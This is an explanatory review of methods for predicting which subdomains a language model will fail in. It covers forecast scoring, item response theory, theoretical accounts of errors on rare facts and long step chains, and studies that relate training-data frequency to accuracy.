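# Predicting in advance which subdomains an AI model will fail in

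## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer most medical or legal questions correctly and still fail often in one specialty, in one country's law or on one kind of task. Its average score does not show where it fails. Predicting subdomain failure means identifying those weak areas before anyone has tested the model in them. Researchers also study this problem as performance prediction and anticipatory evaluation.

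Suppose a hospital group wants to use one model in ten specialties. The model has a good average score on medical questions, but the group's doctors have time to write and mark test questions in only two specialties. They want to test the two where the model is weakest, so they have to guess which those are without test results for each specialty.

A model's accuracy can differ widely between subdomains. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test of clinical questions outside the standard guidelines, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 72.7% correctly in obstetrics and gynaecology and 23.5% in neurology. Some of that gap is probably luck, because every model's obstetrics score is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests a set of only 11 questions, and the other eight models got between 18% and 36% of them right. The low neurology score is less likely to be luck, since eight of the nine models did worst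 there.

A subdomain is any part of a field for which one can measure accuracy separately. It can be defined by topic, as in the hospital's case, or by language, place or kind of task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

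The name of a specialty is often too imprecise to identify a subdomain. Neurology had the highest diagnostic accuracy of any specialty, 0.949, in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026). A forecast that "neurology is weak" would have been badly wrong about that test, though right about another test.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem by having models predict yes-or-no outcomes from rows of data in medicine, finance, social surveys and other areas, with several outcomes per dataset. Only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores lay between datasets. The rest lay between tasks on the same dataset, so a good result on one task was little reassurance about the others. Some outcomes are harder for anyone to predict, and dividing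 each score by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the answers raised the share between datasets to 53%. Skill therefore seems to cluster by subject, but raw accuracy clusters much less, and raw accuracy is what affects the hospital's patients.

### Three things one might forecast

The hospital could ask for a forecast of the model's failure rate, such as 40% of nephrology questions. It needs that number to decide whether to use the model in nephrology. To choose which two specialties to test, it needs only a ranking from weakest to strongest, and a forecaster can get the ranking right even if every predicted failure rate is off by 20 points. Once the model is in use, doctors will need to know which answers to check, so they will want a forecast of whether the model will get each question right.

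Averaging item forecasts over a representative set of questions gives a predicted failure rate, but the forecasts for individual items can't be recovered from that rate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). That average doesn't show how the model's chances differ between an easy AIME problem and a hard one.

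Jaggedness, the usual word for a model's unevenness, refers specifically to large differences in performance between tasks that look equally hard to people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes "jaggedness profiles" for models, counts a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people. An experienced doctor's sense of which specialties are hard would be a decent forecast of where a smooth model would fail, but it would miss the failures that come from jaggedness.

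### What a forecaster can know beforehand

At minimum, a forecaster has a written description of the task, covering the content and format of the questions and how the answers will be graded. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, use only this description. They remove dataset names from it and ask a language model to predict the score. Anyone can write such a description, even for a test that does not exist yet.

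Knowing what a model was trained on would help a forecaster, but outsiders rarely know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including the mix of languages and subjects in their training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies were most opaque. Forecasters therefore use stand-ins, such as how often a subject appears in a public collection of web text. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports scores, so a high published score may partly reflect memory of the questions.

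Published scores are still useful because scores on different benchmarks are correlated. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the pattern in the scores. They could predict the rest of a model's scores from five benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 points. But that error is for whole benchmarks, and the error in a small subdomain could be much larger. They also warn that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails. *AGORA* (2026), a test of document work in eight workplace domains, found that a model can score well overall and still be unreliable in its weak domains.

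The richest source for a forecast is the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads a question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded them at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to get right and those it got wrong, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. A direction learned from trivia also predicted correctness on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but it did little better than guessing on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

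Most outsiders can use only the description and the published scores. Activations are available if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that define the network), and training data is available only occasionally. An outsider who can run the model can also give it real cases without knowing the answers. Ren and colleagues found that the spread of a model's predictions on such cases was a strong signal of how well it would do. Asking the model to rate its own skill at a task worked less reliably.

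### Four candidate warning signs

An obvious possible cause of failure in a subdomain is a lack of training data about it. Training-data density is the share of a model's training text that bears on a given fact, topic or task. It is low in the long tail, the very large number of facts and topics that each appear only rarely. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that models were stronger in common specialties such as gastroenterology than in niche ones such as paediatric surgery. It gives the amount of training data as the likely reason, which is plausible but conjectural.

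Guideline maturity means how settled, complete and current the written professional guidance in a subdomain is. Models might also fail more often where it is low, because when guidelines are missing, out of date or in conflict, there is no single right answer for a model to learn or for graders to mark against.

Compositionality is the degree to which a task requires combining the results of smaller tasks. A model can get every smaller task right and still get the whole task wrong. The composition gap is the share of cases in which this happens.

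The last candidate is base-rate variety, which is how much base rates differ from one part of a field to another. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a population, and it may be one in ten at a specialist clinic and one in a thousand at a general practice. There is some reason to worry about this variety, because Ren and colleagues found that models often ranked cases well but set nearly all their probabilities too high, or nearly all too low.

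There is no agreed measure of guideline maturity or base-rate variety. Researchers could score maturity by the number of guidelines, the years since the last revision or the strength of the evidence behind the recommendations, and a specialty might score high on one of these and low on another. For base-rate variety, they could use the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, or the standard deviation. A study that links either sign to model failure has shown the link only for the measure it used.

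### Measuring how good a forecast was

The usual measure for forecasts of failure rates is mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual rates. If the forecasts for three specialties are 70%, 60% and 50% and the results are 60%, 65% and 50%, the errors are 10, 5 and 0 percentage points, and the mean absolute error is 5 points.

For an order, researchers use rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly right). Suppose a forecaster ranks five subdomains 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from weakest to strongest, and their true ranks turn out to be 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, and with n subdomains the formula is

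rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

With five specialties, a random order would score 0.8 or better one time in fifteen, since 8 of the 120 possible orders do. Rho also gives every part of the order equal weight, which may not suit the user. A hospital that tests the two specialties with the lowest forecasts would have caught the two weakest in this example. Had the true ranks been 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, rho would have been higher, at 0.9, but the hospital would have missed one of the two weakest.

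Forecasts for single items need two measures. One is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two successes had forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures had 0.7 and 0.2, the success has the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a simple linear probe of one model's activations when the model reasons at length before answering, and 0.76 for a more flexible probe.

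Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the items with a forecast of 70% should be successes. A forecaster can do well on either calibration or AUROC and badly on the other. For example, one who gives 0.99 to every success and 0.98 to every failure has a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration. A useless forecaster can also get a high AUROC, for instance when someone pools easy and hard tests.

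### Ability minus difficulty

Many forecasting methods rest on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Its simplest version gives each test-taker one ability and each question one difficulty:

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27% when ability is one unit below. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use this relationship to show how much an average depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model has an ability of 1, and a test contains easy questions of difficulty 0 and hard ones of difficulty 2. The same model averages 68% if nine in ten questions are easy and 50% if half are. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs an explicit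 theory of capability, treats average accuracy and this kind of ability as two different ideas of what a model can do.

To fit the formula, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models of widely varying strength on most of their benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts per question, and estimated the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together from the results. This method can estimate a question's difficulty only after models have tried it, and Zhou and colleagues point out that most methods of this type cannot handle new questions. Forecasters therefore need another way to estimate difficulty.

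Giving each model a single ability number is a bigger problem for forecasting by subdomain. If the formula held exactly, the same questions would be hardest for every model, and the abler of two models would have the better chance on every question, so no model could have a weak spot of its own. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, acknowledges that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities. *PhysicianBench* (2026) provides a mild counterexample to the formula. GPT-5.5 led in seven of eight groups of specialties, but in nephrology and urology it scored 29.2% against 33.3% for the best of Anthropic's Claude models. A four-point gap is weak evidence on its own, but the ranking of models also changed from domain to domain in *AGORA*.

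### Held-out tests and baselines

A held-out benchmark test is stricter than a test on new questions from a familiar benchmark, because the forecaster has seen no results from the held-out benchmark and so can't have learned its quirks. Zhou and colleagues ran both tests on several assessors, which are models that learn to predict whether another model will succeed on a given question. An assessor that used a numerical summary of the question's words had an average AUROC of 0.81 on new questions from familiar benchmarks. On held-out benchmarks, its average fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. For another assessor, which used ratings of what each question demands, the average fell from 0.84 to 0.75. The hospital has no results from its own ten specialties, so the held-out figures are the relevant ones.

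Every forecast also needs a baseline, a simple rule that it has to beat. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT-5's forecasts missed by 14.8 points on average. How good that is depends on how much the scores vary, and always guessing the overall average would have missed by 23.0. (That average was calculated from the results being forecast, so no real forecaster could have known it.) For single items, the overall average is a weak baseline because it gives every item the same forecast. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5, even though its calibration can be excellent. Easily measured features of the items make a stronger baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted from activations whether a model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657.

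The overall average cannot rank subdomains, because it gives each one the same forecast. A fairer baseline for rankings is the order of difficulty already seen in other models. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on diagnosis through conversation in 16 specialties and found that mostly the same specialties were hard for all of them, with pulmonology the worst at 26.9% on average. A forecast of an eighth model's weak specialties has to be more accurate than a copy of that list.

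## Theory: why thin data and chained steps should cause errors

Theory is mainly relevant to two of the four warning signs, low training-data density and compositionality. Three arguments give reasons to expect errors where data is thin, and simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect them in long chains of steps. Real subdomains only partly meet the assumptions behind the arguments and the arithmetic.

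### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts about them, so a model's answer is a guess unless the date was in its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary and prove a lower limit on how often a model will state them wrongly. The limit is roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

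The proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If we remove one of the 1,000 at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text lacks that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same source is in almost the same position, so the chance that it concerns someone new is also about 20%. The birthdays that appear once only indicate how much is missing, and the errors fall mainly on people whose birthdays the text never gives.

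A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant. It is calibrated if the probability it gives to statements matches, on average, how often such statements occur in real text. About 20% of real birthday statements concern people who were not in the model's training data, so a calibrated base model will produce dates for such people about 20% of the time. For each of them, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A calibrated base model that always answers will therefore get roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong, provided that each person comes up as often in the questions as in real text.

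The exact limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With s at 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep it to about 20.1%, so the limit is nearly exact. But with only 10,000 examples the third term alone comes to 90 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum disappears. For a small subdomain, then, the 20% is a reasonable estimate with no proof behind it.

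The proof also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and that each fact has only one wording. Dropping either assumption would probably raise the error rate. Dropping a third assumption, that every answer is independent of the others, could lower it, because a model could perhaps infer unseen facts from related ones, as a doctor can often guess a rare drug's side effects from those of similar drugs. *Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala partly allow for this in a weaker version of their assumptions, which lets some unseen statements be more likely to be true than others, up to a fixed factor.

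Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that usually appear several times in training data. Yet models have been notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, which should be among those repeated facts. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store everything in their training data. If so, counting facts that appear only once will miss some weak subdomains.

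A model can escape the limit by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never errs, but its output is a poor match for the text people write. Conversely, according to *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), perfect calibration on rare facts could force a model to give some probability to statements it has never seen, which may be false.

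For the hospital, a model that abstains on 20% of questions is safer than one that guesses, but it answers hardly any more of them correctly. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for abstaining, so a subdomain full of rare facts would still get a low score. Looking up the answer can both prevent the error and raise the score.

### Guessing between known points

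The singleton bound treats each fact as unrelated to the rest. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) instead assumes that the answer to one question helps predict the answers to similar ones. It places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and the answers change along the line as a random walk. The AI model has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between them.

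For a task at x, between known points at a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

If the known points are at 0 and 8, the error is 4 × 4/8 = 2 in the middle of the gap and 1 × 7/8 = 0.875 at position 1. Doubling the density of known points shortens the gaps to 4 and halves the error in the middle of a gap to 2 × 2/4 = 1.

With λ known points per unit of length, scattered at random, the average error is 1/(3λ), so it also halves, from 0.33 to 0.17, as λ goes from 1 to 2. To derive this, Gans first shows that the average error within a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. The average gap is 1/λ long, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it is 2/λ long on average. One sixth of 2/λ is 1/(3λ).

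Gans illustrates the effect of long gaps with a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Scaling up a model in this way reduces its errors but leaves it just as uneven.

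Doubling the density of data points may not improve an individual weak spot. If the new points fall at random, a gap of average length has a 37% chance of getting none of them, and the error inside it then does not change.

The basic model is flawed as a forecasting tool because it assumes that known points are equally dense everywhere. Weak spots then depend only on where the points happened to fall, and no feature of a subdomain would predict them. Gans mentions varying density as an extension, and the hospital needs that version. If nephrology had half the density of cardiology, and answers changed equally fast in both, its average squared error would be about twice as large. In a subject with regular patterns, though, a few known points may be enough to cover a long stretch.

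Gans chose the random walk to make the mathematics tractable, and does not suggest that real knowledge follows one. To use the formula on real tasks, a forecaster would need a way to measure the distance between them. The formula also gives squared errors on a numerical scale, and halving those may not halve the number of wrong diagnoses.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Models also learn skills from text, such as how to continue a sequence of numbers. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, or quanta, which a network has either learned or not. Under this proposal, the network learns quanta in order of how often they help predict the training text, starting with the most frequent. These frequencies follow a power law, in which the kth most frequent quantum helps in a share of cases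 proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

Michaud and colleagues also assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill. If the minimum is 1,000 and the training set has a billion examples, the network learns every skill needed for at least one example in a million, and none that are rarer. With twice the data, the cut-off moves to one in two million.

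The measured value of α for Pythia, a family of open language models, is 0.083. At that value, doubling the data would increase the number of learned skills by about 90%. But the new skills are all rare, so the part of the model's average text-prediction error that training can remove would fall by only about 5%. Large improvements in rare subdomains could therefore produce only a very small improvement in the average.

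The evidence for the theory is good on an artificial task and weaker for language. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles that appeared with different frequencies. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while their average performance improved smoothly. In the Pythia language models, predictions of most words improved gradually as the models grew. That fits the theory only if most words depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also grouped 10,000 of one model's predictions by the skill each seemed to use. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the theory, but the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2, which is larger than the difference.

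Later researchers have mostly kept the idea that skills arrive in order but disagreed about what sets the order. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) supports the view that frequency does. It suggests that training adjusts the parts of a network that serve common skills much faster than those that serve rare ones, so the skills arrive in stages. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory accurately predicts how performance improves with model size but usually underestimates how fast it improves with more training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extended the theory so that model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many skills a model learns. In that version, a bigger model helps little in a subdomain where text is scarce.

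The assumption that skills are independent has less support. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found, on an artificial task, that networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of data to learn a narrow skill, because that skill depended on others. If the same holds in medicine, a count of texts about paediatric surgery would understate what a model can learn about it, because much of the relevant knowledge appears in texts about other areas of medicine.

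Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed models from four families through their training on 91 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or naming a country's capital. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on these tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber, which learned mainly from ordinary language, and Crystal, whose training data was weighted towards code. This counts slightly against the frequency theory, because such different data should have changed the order more, unless the tasks rank similarly by frequency in both datasets.

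Models usually learned a task built from other tasks after they had learned its parts, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned the combined task before at least one part. Liu and colleagues could also predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training from how similar the model's internal activity on that task was to its activity on other tasks. However, they recorded this activity only on prompts the model had answered correctly, so the method could not have identified a task the model never gets right.

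### Long chains of steps

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get ten steps in a row right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and twenty steps about 36% of the time. This calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, every step is equally likely to fail, errors are independent, and the model never corrects them.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task a model can do at a given rate of success:

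number of steps = ln(success rate)/ln(step accuracy).

By this calculation, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 13 steps without error if its accuracy is 95% per step, and about 69 steps if it is 99%. A model could therefore perform almost equally well in two subdomains on short questions but very differently on long procedures.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. He used results from the evaluator METR, which had tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. If the chance of failure is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour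 tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

Errors in real tasks are often correlated, because some cases are harder than others at every step. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its cases and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95%. If errors were independent, a model with that average would complete 60% of ten-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. This model completes 67% and 56%, because it always completes the easy half, however long the tasks are.

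Differences between the steps of one task have the opposite effect. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles were concentrated on a few hard steps. If nine steps are certain to succeed and the tenth has a 50% chance, the average step accuracy is again 95%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time instead of the 60% expected if all ten steps were equally hard. A forecaster would then learn more from checking whether a procedure contains the hard step than from counting its steps.

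Self-correction can greatly increase the share of tasks a model completes. If the model in the first example corrected four out of five of its errors, only 1% of its steps would stay wrong, and it would complete 90% of ten-step tasks and 82% of twenty-step ones.

Some models instead get worse after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, with the full list and instructions in the prompt. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model in one comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same problem.

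This effect begins only after a first error, so it cannot lower the success rate on a task that a single error ruins. It matters when a model can still recover. The Qwen3 models no longer showed it when they reasoned at length before answering. A separate test measured how many steps models could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, which by the formula means about one error in 10,000 steps. The next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. At GPT-5's error rate, the length of an ordinary procedure would hardly matter, though steps in a hospital are harder than looking up and adding numbers.

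In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* abandoned the constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. If so, agents would succeed at long tasks more often than the simple formula implies. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had pointed out in 2025. In the example of easy and hard cases above, 67% of tasks survive the first ten steps and 83% of those survive the next ten, although the risk within each case never changes. The second figure is higher because many of the hard cases have already failed.

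In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that curves of success against task length cannot separate these explanations, however good the data. Repeated runs of the same task help, because the agreement between runs shows how much tasks differ. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the repeated runs were evidence against a failure rate that stays level or falls. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Zhao proposes settling the question by testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

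### Predictions for subdomains

The singleton bound predicts that a model working from memory will make the most factual errors in subdomains where the largest share of facts appears only once in the training data. The total amount of text is a poor guide, because a model could make fewer errors in a small specialty whose textbooks repeat the same few hundred facts than in a large one full of unique case reports. No experiment can refute the proof, but one could show that the bound is useless for forecasting. This would be the case if researchers counted how many documents mention each fact and found that error rates across subdomains did not follow the share of facts that appear once.

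If the density of known examples varies between subdomains, Gans's model predicts that a subdomain's average squared error will be inversely proportional to its density, and that good and bad answers will lie close together even in strong subdomains. The model would be wrong if errors were no larger far from known examples than near them. It also implies that if density grows by the same factor everywhere, the ratio of error between weak and strong subdomains will stay the same. A weak subdomain that caught up without a greater relative gain in density would therefore count against the model.

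Under the quantization model, an AI model should be unable to use a skill that has fewer than a minimum number of examples and competent at it above that minimum, whereas in Gans's model errors rise gradually as data thins out. The best test would be to train two models on the same texts in different proportions. If both learned the same skills in the same order despite the different frequencies, frequency could not determine the order.

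If each step in a chain can fail, models should be weaker in subdomains with long procedures, even where training text is plentiful. The predicted success rate on a task is the product of the accuracies on its single steps. The argument would be wrong if success did not fall as researchers lengthened a task while step accuracy stayed the same. A success rate above the product would suggest correlated errors or self-correction. A lower rate could mean that steps become harder in combination, for instance because concepts interfere with each other inside the model.

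## Counts of training data and accuracy on rare facts

If a lack of data causes errors, models should do worse on facts that rarely appear in their training text. Testing this requires counting how often each fact appears in collections too large for anyone to read. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) made one of the first counts on that scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*.

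### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, whatever the connection, because a search for the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" would miss most of the ways a writer can convey that fact. They used an entity linker, a program that recognises names in a text and matches them to entries in a database. They ran it on 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections, including several that developers had used to train language models. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They also ran it on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it contained both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer.

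The count of relevant documents is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and 40% contained none. This error matters less when the counts are used for ranking than when exact counts are needed, as long as the share of useless documents is similar for rare and common facts.

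BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents in its training text were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. A fact with ten relevant documents has usually appeared more than once, so the singleton bound would have explained only part of BLOOM's errors. Extra text also helped much less than in Gans's model, where a thousandfold increase in density would cut the average squared error to a thousandth. BLOOM's share of wrong answers fell only from 75% to just under 45%, although squared error and the share of wrong answers are different measures.

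Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They measured human accuracy on Natural Questions by comparing one person's answer with those of four others. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models were least accurate on them. But the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison shows that rare facts are easy to look up and doesn't show whether they are easy to remember.

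Kandpal and colleagues got stronger evidence by retraining a model. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, one of the five collections. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection), and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had already failed most of them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general and may explain a small part of the drop.

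Accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention Dante, or the number that mention Florence, but mainly because famous names often appear together. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither of these simpler counts was related to accuracy. A forecaster therefore has to count pairs, which requires knowing the answers. The hospital could take pairs, such as drugs and their side effects, from a reference book.

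### Using an open collection in place of a secret one

Most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders have to count documents in other collections, which would be of little practical use if every collection gave a different result. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents in each of their five collections. The rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The lowest values all involved Wikipedia, and the correlations among the other four collections were at least 0.94.

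Kandpal and colleagues saw the similarity between collections of web text as a problem, because it suggests that a developer who adds a new source will mostly get more of the same facts. The similarity helps with forecasting, though, because an outsider can count the documents about each fact in an open collection and expect nearly the same ranking in a secret one. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI had not released. They scaled up the counts from an open collection to the size of GPT-3's training set, and accuracy again rose with the count.

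The high correlations come from general-knowledge questions in English, most of which had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped every question with a count of zero, reasoning that the linker had probably made a mistake. Agreement could be much worse for a rare disease that appears in two documents of one collection and none of another.

### Page views, numbers and pictures

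Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, looked for a predictor that needs only the question. They chose monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which anyone can easily look up. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They built it from a public database of facts to include many obscure subjects.

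The test covered ten models. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.1 for one of the smallest and about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3. If the logarithm follows a bell curve among both the right and the wrong answers, a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, and a correlation of 0.1 to an AUROC below 0.6. Page views therefore predicted correct answers moderately well for the strongest model but were nearly useless for the weakest, which answered few questions correctly even about popular subjects.

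Accuracy also depended on the kind of relation. Models did well on questions about a subject's country even when the subject was obscure, probably because names often suggest the country. On questions about occupations, authors and directors, accuracy was low and, for the larger models, followed popularity closely. Low page views will therefore predict failures that do not happen in subdomains where the answers are easy to guess. When the answer is hard to guess, a model tends to give a common one. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model that assumes someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

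Frequency in the training data has also affected accuracy on tasks that follow rules. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested models on arithmetic and unit conversion and counted how often the numbers in each problem appeared in the training text. In some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. The models had evidently not fully learned the rules of arithmetic.

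*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) compared a model's written reasoning on ordinary problems with its reasoning on unusual versions of them. In three of four tasks, the model relied more on memorised patterns in the unusual versions. These patterns often did not fit the problem, which led to more errors.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) counted how often concepts appeared in the images and captions used for training. Accuracy in recognising a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time its frequency was multiplied by the same factor. For instance, if going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about five more. Accuracy was much lower for concepts that never appeared in the data than for the rest.

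This pattern makes forecasting easier because only large ratios between counts matter. When some subjects have a thousand times as much text as others, a count that is off by a factor of two will barely change the forecast. The pattern also suggests that a developer who doubles the text on a weak specialty will see only a small gain in accuracy.

### Bigger models and models that reason

Early studies disagreed about how much increasing a model's size improves its accuracy on rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that size mainly helps with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that it also helps with rare facts, but very slowly. Extending the trend for BLOOM models, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human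 accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. That is about six million times as many parameters as the largest BLOOM model has.

Small models still do poorly on rare facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) examined nanochat, a model whose training text is public, and counted only documents verified to contain the answer to each question. Nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. *PretrainRL* (2026) reports PopQA scores of 13%, 16% and 19% for versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

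The results are different for the largest models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but cannot retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. They counted a fact as stored if the model supplied the answer in more than half of its attempts. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the article, two wordings in the original direction and two in reverse. For a fact about the band Oasis, the original question is where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

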